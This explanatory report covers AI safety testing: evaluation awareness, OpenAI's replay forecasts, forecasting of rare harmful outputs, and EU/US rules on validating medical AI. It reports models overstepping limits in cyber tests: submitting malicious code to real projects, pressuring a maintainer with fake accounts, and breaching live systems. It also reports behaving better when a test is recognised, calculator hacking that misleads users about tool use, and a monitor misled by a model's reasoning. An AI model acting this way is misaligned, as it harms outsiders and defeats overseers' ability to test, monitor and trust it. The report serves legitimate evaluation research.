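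Researchers measure how often a model says that it is in a test by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. This rate is only a lower bound on how often the model recognises tests, because it can recognise one without saying so. The rate can also change during training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that it rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Whether recognition changes behaviour is the hardest of the three to establish, because researchers have to alter what the model recognises without changing anything else. Several teams have done this by strengthening or suppressing the internal signals that accompany recognition of a test. Li and colleagues report that this changed safety-relevant behaviour, so recognition can affect test results in at least some models.

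### OpenAI's measurements on GPT-5.2

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They compared real ChatGPT conversations with traditional tests, including maths problems, programming tasks and *alignment tests*, which check whether a model schemes or cheats. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each full record and labelled it as a test or real use. Other copies searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone oversees its work.

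| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the record as a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model says it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, none found in others |
| Model's reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious cues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". It recognised private tests as easily as public ones, so familiarity with published questions can't be the whole explanation. In most of the real conversations it mislabelled, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

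The team also tested *replayed conversations*, in which the model writes a new reply to an earlier real conversation. All three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations. The detector therefore labelled at most about 14% of the replays as tests, and the other two rates were at most about 0.05% and 0.3%. Replays are evidently much harder to recognise than traditional tests.

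The detector's near-perfect score does not mean that GPT-5.2 knew it was in a test almost every time, because the detector had the whole record and was asked directly, while the model doing the task may never have considered the question. The model may also have recognised many tests without saying so. The true share probably lies between the two measures. Williams and colleagues also had a model judge whether reasoning about being tested influenced GPT-5.2's decisions. This influence seemed more common in alignment tests than in replays, but the judgement rests on the written reasoning, not an experiment.

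A false alarm rate of 5.38% is high for a model in everyday use. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, only about 2% of the conversations the detector flagged would be tests, so a model that behaved less carefully whenever it suspected a test would mostly do so with real people.

### A UK test that reached a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

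In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had called the people it targeted "personas", which suggests that it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code. The model worked from a summary of its earlier steps, to which the researchers added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with a second model simulating the responses of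 websites and tools. Separately, they asked the first model about the situation.

The clarifications changed the model's answers about the attack but didn't stop it from attacking. With about four of them, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays, which by the rule of three would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 88%. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays (Wilson interval 4% to 30%).

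A tester who had only asked Mythos 5 questions would have concluded that it understood the limits and would respect them. Other models had the same problem. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they said it would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on how the question was worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

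Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the model of "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured conclusions that let it finish the task. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the team found pointed towards a simulation. But the replays began after the model had chosen its plan, so they may partly measure its tendency to stick to a plan.

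### Why better conduct is hard to interpret

The institute's researchers then ran eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason given in its chain of thought when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
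|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
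| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 scored the same, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it predicted that the attack would fail. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have carried it out.

Anthropic's models newer than Mythos 5 did far better and gave the right reasons. But they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, but it identified an alignment test 45% of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for.

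Suppose a newer model still attacked in 60% of the exercises it thought were ordinary, but never in those it recognised as alignment tests. If it recognised 99.5% of the exercises as tests, it would attack in 0.3% of runs, the same rate as Mythos 5.1. A model that had really improved could get the same score. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't determine how much of the decrease comes from real improvement and how much from recognising tests.

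Looking only at runs in which the model never mentions a test would not settle the matter, because the model may recognise a test without saying so. More runs without an attempt would not settle it either. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, which puts the upper bound on its rate of attempts near 1%, or 3% if only the 100 different exercises count as independent, but this bound applies only to situations that look as much like a test as these did.

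GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that its tools' responses were fabricated. Although a model may be more careful when it suspects that its conduct is being judged, suspecting that nothing around it is real may have the opposite effect. Its 32% rate could therefore overstate how often it would carry out such attacks on the real internet. The attacks still went beyond its instructions, even in a simulation.

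### When models took real systems for part of a test

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four earlier incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left the connection open, so the tests themselves caused harm. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's live database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded and changed a real company's user records.

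The models' mistakes varied. Mythos 5 and an internal research model described the real internet as a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption about the machines it found, after repeatedly trying to abandon a task that had become impossible.

Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool response from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies labelled 79% of the responses as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly recognised such signs for only 1% of its actions. A test that measured only how well the model could distinguish real systems from simulated ones would have missed this failure.

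Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real. When the model was about to commit to its plan, the share of replays in which it noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed near 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

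Prohibiting access changed Opus 4.7's behaviour more than adding evidence that the company was real. The model acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays and 67% of those with that evidence. The rate fell to 23% when a notice on the company's system prohibited access, and to zero when the instructions prohibited it.

In July, Anthropic had said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. These experiments led it to conclude in September that it had inferred the models' beliefs too confidently from their written reasoning. It also found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers about a test when told that no operator would read them, compared with 13% otherwise.

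Anthropic's tests before release did not include an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, but the company has since built one. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The last two figures are far higher than the UK institute's 1% and 0.3%, but Anthropic counted more kinds of action, such as faking an identity, and its testing software tried to provoke them. In every harmful run, the model had correctly treated some part of the situation as fake. The results can't show whether it would have been as careless in a real situation.

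### What testers can do about it

One response is to count bad behaviour in a test as evidence of a fault even when the model writes that the situation isn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend this because models also write this about real situations. For example, OpenAI found reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its staff's real use of one model. The rule stops developers from dismissing a failure too easily, but it doesn't show how often the failure would occur in use, or how far to trust a model that behaved well.

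Li and colleagues want developers to measure how recognisable each test is and to publish the result beside the safety score. Readers could then give less weight to a clean result from a test that every model recognises. But a model's ability to detect a test when asked doesn't show how often it considers unprompted whether it is being tested. The method also assumes that the model answers honestly, which neither Li and colleagues nor earlier researchers have checked.

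Replays with altered evidence come closer to showing what causes an action, as they did for Opus 4.7, but they usually start from a record in which the model has already misbehaved. Anthropic found that a reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The result of a replay can therefore depend on where the researchers insert the new evidence.

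Isolating tests from the internet protects outsiders, and UK AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. Monitoring adds protection if the monitor does not rely on the model's own account. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Neither isolation nor monitoring makes a test better at predicting how a model will behave in use.

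More realistic tests address the problem most directly. Developers can remove obvious cues such as exam-style wording, but they can't be sure which others remain. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations, and the style of the original writer still affected whether other models took the conversation for a test. OpenAI's low rates for replays suggest that such traces matter little in ordinary chat. Realism is harder for agents, which interact with websites, files and other people. Simulating these can reveal to the model that it is being tested, while using real ones means that its actions can affect people outside the test.

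## OpenAI's replay of real conversations before release

OpenAI's researchers replay people's recent conversations with the previous model, mainly to predict how often a new model will misbehave once people are using it. Williams and colleagues call the method *deployment simulation*. These conversations supply the inputs, so nobody has to write test questions. GPT-5.2 rarely identified such replays as tests, which makes the results easier to trust.

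### How a replay works

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and cut each conversation off straight after the chosen message.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list and freeze the instructions that a grading model will use for each one. The share of replies that the grader marks as misbehaviour is the forecast.
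5. After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

Freezing the graders matters because a stricter grader after release would make the model seem to have got worse.

Williams and colleagues use X → Y to mean that model X writes the last reply in conversations that people had with model Y. For a given kind of misbehaviour, *r*(X → Y) is the rate in the replay and *r*(X) is the rate after X's release. The forecast for GPT-5.4, for example, was *r*(5.4 → 5.2), the rate at which GPT-5.4 misbehaved when it continued conversations that people had started with GPT-5.2.

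The team measured how far a forecast was from the actual rate with a ratio:

error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

If the actual rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 in 100,000 are both off by a factor of 2. A rate of zero would make this factor infinite, so the team estimated the rate for *K* cases in *N* replies as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1).

OpenAI applied the method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. It removed identifying information and excluded data from business customers, the developer interface, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The forecasts may therefore be less accurate for the excluded groups and uses.

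The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly involved misleading the user, for example by inventing the result of a web search. Sycophancy, the fault in the withdrawn GPT-4o update, was not on the list, although one category covered replies that reinforce delusions.

### Predicting whether misbehaviour will rise or fall

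The team compared the replays with an existing OpenAI test, a set of real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. These *challenging prompts* cover nine of the 20 categories. If a new model does worse on them than the old model, one would naturally expect it to do worse in use too.

The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the direction of a change, over the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

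| Changes counted | Replays | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold, in the nine shared categories | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Any size, in the nine shared categories | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| At least 1.5-fold, in all 20 categories | 84% | not available |

The figures for changes of any size are closer to what a developer can expect from a forecast, because before release the developer doesn't yet know which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. It is still reasonable to look at large changes separately, since they matter most.

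Three of the challenging prompts' six errors on large changes concerned extremism. No model gave an extremist answer to any of these prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, but the rate in real use rose twice and fell once. Without extremism, the replays were right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10, a small difference based on few cases. The extremism results still favour the replays, which detected changes that the challenging prompts could not.

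### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, gives a median error of 1.5. Williams and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates, across 60 combinations of category and release. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and a forecaster who copied the previous model's rates would also rank them mostly correctly.

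The team therefore tested whether the replays gave better predictions than assuming that nothing would change. Before looking at GPT-5.4's results, they publicly registered the hypothesis that the replays would do better. The results did not support it. The replays did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66).

The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

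| Category | Forecast from replays | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Compared with assuming that rates would not change, the replays did best where rates changed a lot. Their error was smaller in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. The no-change assumption is hard to beat when rates change little, but a developer can never use it to predict that a new model will be worse.

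The average depended heavily on a few common categories, because of how the team scored the forecasts. For a forecast *p* and *K* cases in *N* real replies, the penalty was

−(*K* × ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) × ln(1 − *p*)) / *N*

This penalty is smallest when *p* equals the observed rate, and a twofold error raises it far more in a common category than in a rare one. The replays had a higher average penalty than the no-change assumption, but would have had a lower one if fabricated facts were excluded. Excluding lying about tools instead would have made the gap much wider.

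The team's second registered hypothesis was that the replays would estimate rates more accurately than the challenging prompts. They did so in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). But the team found and corrected a mistake in the estimates from the challenging prompts after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmation.

### When the forecasts were made

The announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as "pre-registered" and does not mention the failed hypothesis. According to the July paper, the team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they changed the replay software to make it more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

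The main results use the April forecasts, which the team made without knowing the outcomes and so could not have adjusted to fit them. But a company deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts. According to an earlier version of the paper by Williams and colleagues, those beat the no-change assumption in 11 of 20 categories and the challenging prompts in 7 of 9, but neither result was statistically significant.

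### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, a failure that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. For example, it might enter "17 × 24" in the tool and present this to the user as research. OpenAI classes this as *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what its developers wanted.

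Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the team knew of in ChatGPT conversations across these releases. They later ran their automated audit on a replay of GPT-5.1's release and concluded that the audit would have found the behaviour before release. GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking when it wrote new replies in the older conversations, so those conversations did not need to contain it already.

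This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from a single case, the behaviour was fairly common, and the team already knew about it when they ran the audit. The audit might have missed a rarer or subtler failure.

Calculator hacking was already known, but its rate was still hard to predict. The replays suggested that it would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4. Instead it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about 3. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

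The team also audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They had calculated in advance what such a result would mean, assuming that the audit would detect any behaviour that occurred at least 10 times. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.00286% would occur about 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, and the chance of it occurring fewer than 10 times is only 0.5%. Even if there were ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The result is therefore good evidence against new misbehaviour in more than about 0.003% of conversations, provided the audit is as sensitive as they assumed.

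### Where the errors came from

A replay can differ from real use because people start different conversations with the new model, or because the software around the model behaves differently. To separate the two, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. The overall ratio then splits into two parts:

*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

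In the first bracket, only the conversations differ. In the second, the model and the kind of conversation are the same, so any gap must come mostly from the replay software.

The largest error due to the conversations alone was about 2.5-fold, so for calculator hacking, the software must account for at least an eightfold error (21 / 2.5). The team suspects the main cause was running the replays on a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this. If so, the worst errors should shrink, but errors from the software and the conversations can also cancel, so the fix could make some forecasts worse.

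Older conversations may also be a poor guide to current use. For the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week during a single model's release than between one model and the next. This suggests using only the latest conversations, although OpenAI changed system prompts during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

### Simulating an agent's tools

To replay an agent's work, the researchers also have to reproduce its tools. A programming agent may take hundreds of actions, each depending on files and websites that have changed since the original task, and an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems.

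Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model write the responses that the tools would have given. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, its programming agent, and provided the simulating model with several kinds of help:

- the record of the original task, so that an identical action gets an identical response
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run commands
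- a searchable collection of real tool responses from other tasks
- access to network services that allows it to read but not change anything

The original record becomes less useful when the new model takes a different path, as with Waymo's recordings of real drives.

To check how realistic the simulations were, the team showed another copy of GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. This judge wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when it had all four kinds of help. A more capable model might still notice differences. But when GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, the rates of misbehaviour also roughly matched the real ones, which is more direct evidence that the simulation is good enough for forecasting.

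OpenAI piloted replays of ChatGPT conversations before releasing GPT-5.4 and added replays of internal programming tasks for GPT-5.5. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories of programming work.

Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in replays of more than 54,000 internal tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI also reports that Astra has lower *monitorability* than Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to detect misbehaviour from what the model writes. Graders often need to read a model's reasoning to tell deliberate deception from a mistake. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, warnings could have dropped partly because graders missed some misbehaviour.

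### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the team tested a public alternative, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to people who agreed to have their conversations published.

Williams and colleagues had newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these WildChat conversations. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They used the results to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The WildChat results therefore give a rough idea of which failures are common, but are not accurate enough to choose reliably between two similar models.

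Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use. An outside auditor could therefore have found this failure without OpenAI's data. But errors were generally about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools, a kind of use that is rare in WildChat. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

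Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning. When the graders worked without it, the average error in the categories for misleading behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these models. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this means that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that also shows up in dangerous situations, or that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as making things up. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using an older OpenAI model as the judge hardly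 changed the ranking, but that model could share the bias.

### Failures too rare to appear in a replay

Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations. The chance that this happens at least once in a replay of a million conversations is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

By the rule of three, OpenAI would need to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures each day. OpenAI says that in its experiments, replay could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and that it still needs tests designed to provoke rare failures.

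In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures from a much smaller sample. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that gets a safe answer on the first attempt may get a harmful one on the thousandth. The *elicitation probability* of a prompt is the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Even if every answer in a test is safe, some prompts will have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the pattern among the highest can suggest what a larger sample would contain.

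### How the extrapolation works

Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

A higher probability gives a higher score. The method then relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the type called the Gumbel distribution. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the chance of exceeding a high score ψ is

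S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)

Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* = −1/β and *b* = μ/β

Let Q(*n*) be the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Then S(Q(*n*)) = 1/*n*, and solving for Q gives

Q(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger *n*, and convert the result back into a probability with *p* = exp(−e^(−Q)).

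In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 prompts. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The corresponding scores are −2.91 and −2.22, so the score rises by 0.69 when the number of prompts grows tenfold. The developer extends the line:

| Most dangerous prompt in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.91 | 0.000001% |
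| 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.53 | 1% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.83 | 10% |

The developer would probably have seen no harmful answers in the test, but could have predicted that the most dangerous of 100,000 prompts would get a harmful answer about one time in ten.

Many weak prompts can also add up. If people send *n* prompts once each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

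1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will do so, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological subjects. For each subject, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts. To save computation, the team usually measured the chance that the tested model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the probabilities it gives to each word. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results on larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

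The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that a forecast was wrong by a factor of 10.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the most dangerous prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

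The line did better on all three, but its average error of 1.7 still means a factor of about 50. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives a more favourable figure. When the team used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10. The paper also reports that 72% of its forecasts of the most dangerous prompt were within a factor of 10. If that covers the same forecasts as the average of 1.7, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average, and a developer can't tell in advance which forecasts those will be.

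Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, because they make a model look safer than it is. The line's estimate was too low 34% of the time, and the bell curve's was too low 72% of the time.

The team also forecast whether instructions from a business customer might lead a model to choose an undesirable action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The average error in the probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The errors were larger, 0.14 and 0.18 respectively, when no tested instruction had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a forecast is most useful. A model may also behave differently when it can act freely than when it answers such questions.

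### What the extrapolation assumes

The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. People trying to misuse a model will break this assumption if they learn from failed attempts and change their approach. OpenAI's replays have a similar weakness when a new feature leads people to use the model in new ways.

The method also assumes that the highest scores already lie close to the line. Jones and colleagues support this assumption partly by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training, but the analogy does not prove that it holds for every behaviour. With only ten points, a few unusual prompts can tilt the line, and the resulting error grows the further the developer extends it. The experiments covered increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of prompts. Going from thousands of prompts to the billions that a popular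 service receives would be a much longer extrapolation, and it would be impractical to check in advance.

Unlike the audit in OpenAI's replays, the method can't discover a new kind of failure, because someone has to define the behaviour before measuring its probability. A developer could combine the two by finding a worrying behaviour in replayed conversations, estimating its probability in each one, and extrapolating to a full release. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test prompts from past use.

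When a rare behaviour can take many forms, a developer has to estimate its probability by generating a very large number of answers and counting the bad ones. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed with *importance sampling*. They steer the model to misbehave much more often, then give each bad answer less weight to correct for the steering. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in a million attempts and the steered model gives it once in ten. Each occurrence then counts as 0.00001 of a case. A sample of 1,000 steered answers would contain about 100 harmful ones, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million, for the original model.

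*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another method for estimating such probabilities and notes that its results could serve as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. Importance sampling works well only if the steered model produces all the main kinds of harmful answer that the original might give. If it misses one of them, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample may not reveal the problem.

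## What product law asks of validation data in the EU and the US

OpenAI decided for itself whether to replay conversations before a release and which results would stop one. Companies that sell AI for uses such as medical diagnosis have less freedom. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, will require them to test these products on suitable data before selling them. Its duties for medical devices apply from August 2028. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, and its guidance on the evidence it wants for those that use AI was still a draft in October 2026. Neither the Act nor the draft guidance sets a minimum accuracy or a minimum number of test patients.

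### What "validation" means in law

The AI Act uses "validation data" in the engineers' narrow sense of data for tuning. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, which defines the Act's terms, companies use *training data* to fit the numbers a model learns. They use *validation data* to evaluate the trained system and tune the settings it does not learn, and they may take this data from the training set. They use *testing data* for a final "independent evaluation" before the product goes on sale.

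The FDA's draft guidance tells companies to use the word "validation" only as the agency's quality rules define it, and not for training and tuning, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) noted. Those rules defined validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that a device consistently meets the requirements for its intended use. The FDA has since replaced those rules with ones based on an international standard, ISO 13485, so the final guidance may cite a different definition.

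The two meanings of "validate" can mislead a reviewer. Suppose a company's engineers use 2,000 X-rays to choose a detector's alarm threshold, and the company then writes that it "validated" the detector on them. That is correct in the AI Act's terms, but an FDA reviewer would take the results on those X-rays as proof that the product works, although tuning on them has probably inflated the score.

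### An X-ray detector with a gap in its test data

A hypothetical product illustrates how the two sets of rules work. A company wants to sell a model that detects collapsed lungs in adults of all ages in emergency departments. It trained the model on X-rays from five hospitals and tested it on X-rays from a sixth, which sends patients over 80 to a separate unit. The test data therefore includes no patients over 80, although they will account for 15% of the collapsed lungs among the patients the model is used on.

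Before the test, the company decided that the lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity had to be at least 90%. The detector found 376 of 400 collapsed lungs, or 94%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 91% to 96%, so the detector passed. The company didn't know that the detector finds only 70% of collapsed lungs in patients over 80.

With the right mix of ages, 60 of the 400 cases would have been patients over 80, and the detector would have found about 362 cases (90.5%). The lower end of the interval would have been 87%, below the company's 90% threshold, so the detector would have failed. If the company had applied the threshold to the measured sensitivity instead, the detector would have passed even with the right mix, and only separate results for patients over 80 would have revealed the problem.

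### How the AI Act would treat the gap

Medical software counts as *high-risk* under the Act if an outside body has to assess it under medical device law, as the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains. The X-ray detector would probably qualify. The table applies to it the main duties set out in the European Commission's *Article 9*, *Article 10* and *Article 15*.

| Clause | Duty | Would it expose the gap? |
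|---|---|---|
| Article 9(8) | Test before sale against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance | No. The company set a threshold and the detector passed. |
| Article 10(2)(f) and (g) | Look for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and act on them | Only if the company notices that it has no results for patients over 80. |
| Article 10(2)(h) | Identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and ways to fill them | Yes, if someone compares the ages of test patients and future patients. |
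| Article 10(3) | Use data that is relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | Probably, but the company has a possible defence. |
| Article 10(4) | Take account of the place and setting of use | Yes. A hospital that sends older patients elsewhere differs from most emergency departments. |
| Article 15(3) | State the accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions | No. The 94% is correct for the patients tested. |

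The company's defence relies on a sentence in Article 10(3) that lets a combination of data sets meet the requirement. Its training data includes patients over 80, so it could argue that the training and testing data together are representative. On a stricter reading, only data sets with the same purpose can be combined, such as test sets from two hospitals. The wording allows either reading, but the stricter one makes more sense, because results on training data are weak evidence of how well the detector will work on new patients.

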